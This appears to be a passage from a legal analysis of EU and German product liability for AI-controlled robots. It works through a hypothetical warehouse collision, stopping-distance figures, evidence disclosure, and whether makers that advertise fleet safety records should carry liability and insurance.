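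National versions also differ, although the directive is meant to prevent this. Under the directive, courts must presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the presumption easier to obtain. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

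Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, recalls that the European Parliament was already worried in 2017 about robots that learn from their own experience and behave in unforeseeable ways. The EU had also planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A victim who wants to sue a company for using a robot carelessly therefore still depends mainly on national law.

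### A robot that the site made faster

Suppose a German warehouse buys a new robot in 2027. A developer wrote and trained the software, and an integrator installed it in the robot and sold the machine under its own name. The integrator advertised that 300 copies had worked for two years without hurting anyone. All of them had a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second. To clear a backlog, the warehouse raises its robot's limit to 2 metres per second. A month later, a visiting delivery driver steps out from behind some pallets, 1.2 metres in front of the robot, and it hits him.

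The distance the robot needs to stop is:

vt + v² / (2a)

Here v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is how quickly it slows down, which is 2 metres per second squared for this robot. The developer's specification allows a delay of 0.3 seconds. The table compares that with a delay of 0.8 seconds, assuming that the robot was travelling at its limit:

| Delay before braking | At 1.2 metres per second | At 2 metres per second |
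|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | Stops after 0.72 m, without hitting him | Needs 1.6 m and hits him at 1.3 m/s |
| 0.8 seconds | Needs 1.32 m and hits him at 0.7 m/s | Needs 2.6 m and hits him at 2 m/s |

If the delay was 0.3 seconds, the driver would have been unhurt at the old limit. If it was 0.8 seconds, the robot would have hit him at either speed, but the new limit made the collision much worse.

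#### What each company would have to show

The driver could sue the integrator and the developer together, and recover the full amount from either if both are liable. (An injured employee would usually claim from workplace accident insurance instead of suing the employer.)

The developer would try to show that its software reacted in time, or that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions. If the delay was 0.3 seconds, it could argue that the software met its specification and that the higher speed caused the collision. But it would have to explain why its software accepted a limit of 2 metres per second in aisles with blind corners. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, and it is easy to foresee that an operator will be in a hurry. A warning in the manual would not make an otherwise defective robot safe.

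The integrator is answerable for the whole robot, including any defective component it installed. To avoid liability, it would have to show that the robot was safe when delivered and that it neither made nor authorised the change. If it has to pay for a fault in the software, it can try to recover the money from the developer, unless the developer was a small company when it put the software on the market and the integrator had waived that right by contract.

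The warehouse would normally answer under national negligence law. It would want to show that it had assessed the higher speed, checked the sightlines and kept visitors out of the aisles. Under the directive, it could become liable as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the robot and put it back into service. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. Choosing a speed from the maker's menu probably would not count as a substantial modification, but bypassing a lock might.

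Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could count as such a modification. The factory owner, who loaded six years of local learning into a new robot, might therefore be the manufacturer of the modified robot. Kociok's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) advises companies to document every modification, because a company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

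If the delay was 0.8 seconds and the court finds the software defective, the warehouse's change does not reduce what the integrator and the developer owe the driver. They can only try to recover some of it from the warehouse afterwards. If the delay was 0.3 seconds, the case depends on whether a robot that lets users choose a speed of 2 metres per second is as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

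#### Which logs would settle it

| Record | What it would help to establish | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the software and learned parameters on the day | Whether the robot still matched the 300 copies | Integrator or developer |
| History of settings, with times and user accounts | Who raised the limit, and whether the software warned them | Warehouse |
| Times of detection, brake command and slowing down | How long the delay was, and whether software or hardware caused it | Robot or cloud service |
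| Repairs and inspections | Whether the brakes or sensors were worn | Warehouse |
| Near misses by other copies | Whether the developer already knew about slow braking | Developer |

Under the directive, a victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the robot lacked a legally required means of logging its operation. Defendants can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

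German courts can also order disclosure from companies that are not being sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the driver sued only the integrator, the court could still order the warehouse to hand over its settings history. These third parties can sometimes refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption of a defect.

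Germany's parliament heard opposing views on disclosure in April 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Felix Methmann, of the federation of consumer organisations, wanted victims to have a right to information before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for this, because the prospect of a court order already encourages companies to cooperate. Wagner's argument is less convincing if a robot overwrites its logs every few weeks, because the record of the delay may be gone by the time the driver finds a lawyer.

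Engineers can also restage the accident at both speeds, using a dummy and another robot of the same model with the same software and settings. If the second robot always brakes after 0.3 seconds but the log shows 0.8 for the first, the first robot's hardware is the likely cause. The engineers need the exact software from the day of the accident, so the integrator should save a copy before installing any update.

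### Should whoever claims the record accept the liability?

A shared good record helps a maker sell new copies and lets buyers spend less on supervision. If the record turns out to be a poor guide, anyone a robot hits suffers first, and owners of other copies lose money if they have to stop their machines. A maker that does not have to pay for these losses has a reason to apply the record as widely as possible, including to sites that are nothing like those where the copies earned it.

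Liability changes that calculation. Suppose the record helps a maker sell a robot at a profit of €10,000, and an injury costs €500,000. At a site like the earlier ones, with one injury every 1,000 years on average, the expected cost of injuries in the first year is €500. At a site with narrow aisles, with one every 20 years, it is €25,000. A maker that pays for injuries would advertise the record to the first site but hesitate to advertise it to the second, while a maker that does not pay would profit from both sales. A maker's willingness to accept liability is therefore some evidence that it believes the record applies.

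The European Parliament and Council already apply a similar principle to brands. A company that puts its name on somebody else's product counts as a manufacturer, partly because it appears to take responsibility for the product. A seller who tells a warehouse that a new robot has a two-year safety record gives much the same impression. The directive has no separate rule for such claims, but courts consider how a product was presented when they judge its safety.

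Makers might stop publishing their records if they had to pay whenever a record proved misleading, and researchers and buyers would then lose evidence they need. Operators might also become careless if the maker paid for everything. It would be better if the maker stated the software version, speeds and surroundings that the record covers and paid for accidents within those conditions, while the operator paid for accidents caused by its own changes. The companies could agree to this by contract, but under the directive no contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes the injured person.

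Liability also costs money. At the Bundestag hearing, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the new rules could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a place to do business. The cost is hardest to predict for a large fleet of copies. Insurers can plan for independent accidents, but one bad update to 10,000 robots could produce hundreds of claims, and the maker might go bankrupt when victims need compensation.

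Methmann's federation wants lawmakers to set up a compensation fund that uses no public money if such cases start to appear. A&O Shearman reports that the Bundestag has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. For fleets of copies, the amount of cover should depend on how many robots one fault could affect. A maker that advertises the combined record of 10,000 robots should have enough insurance to cover many of them failing at once.
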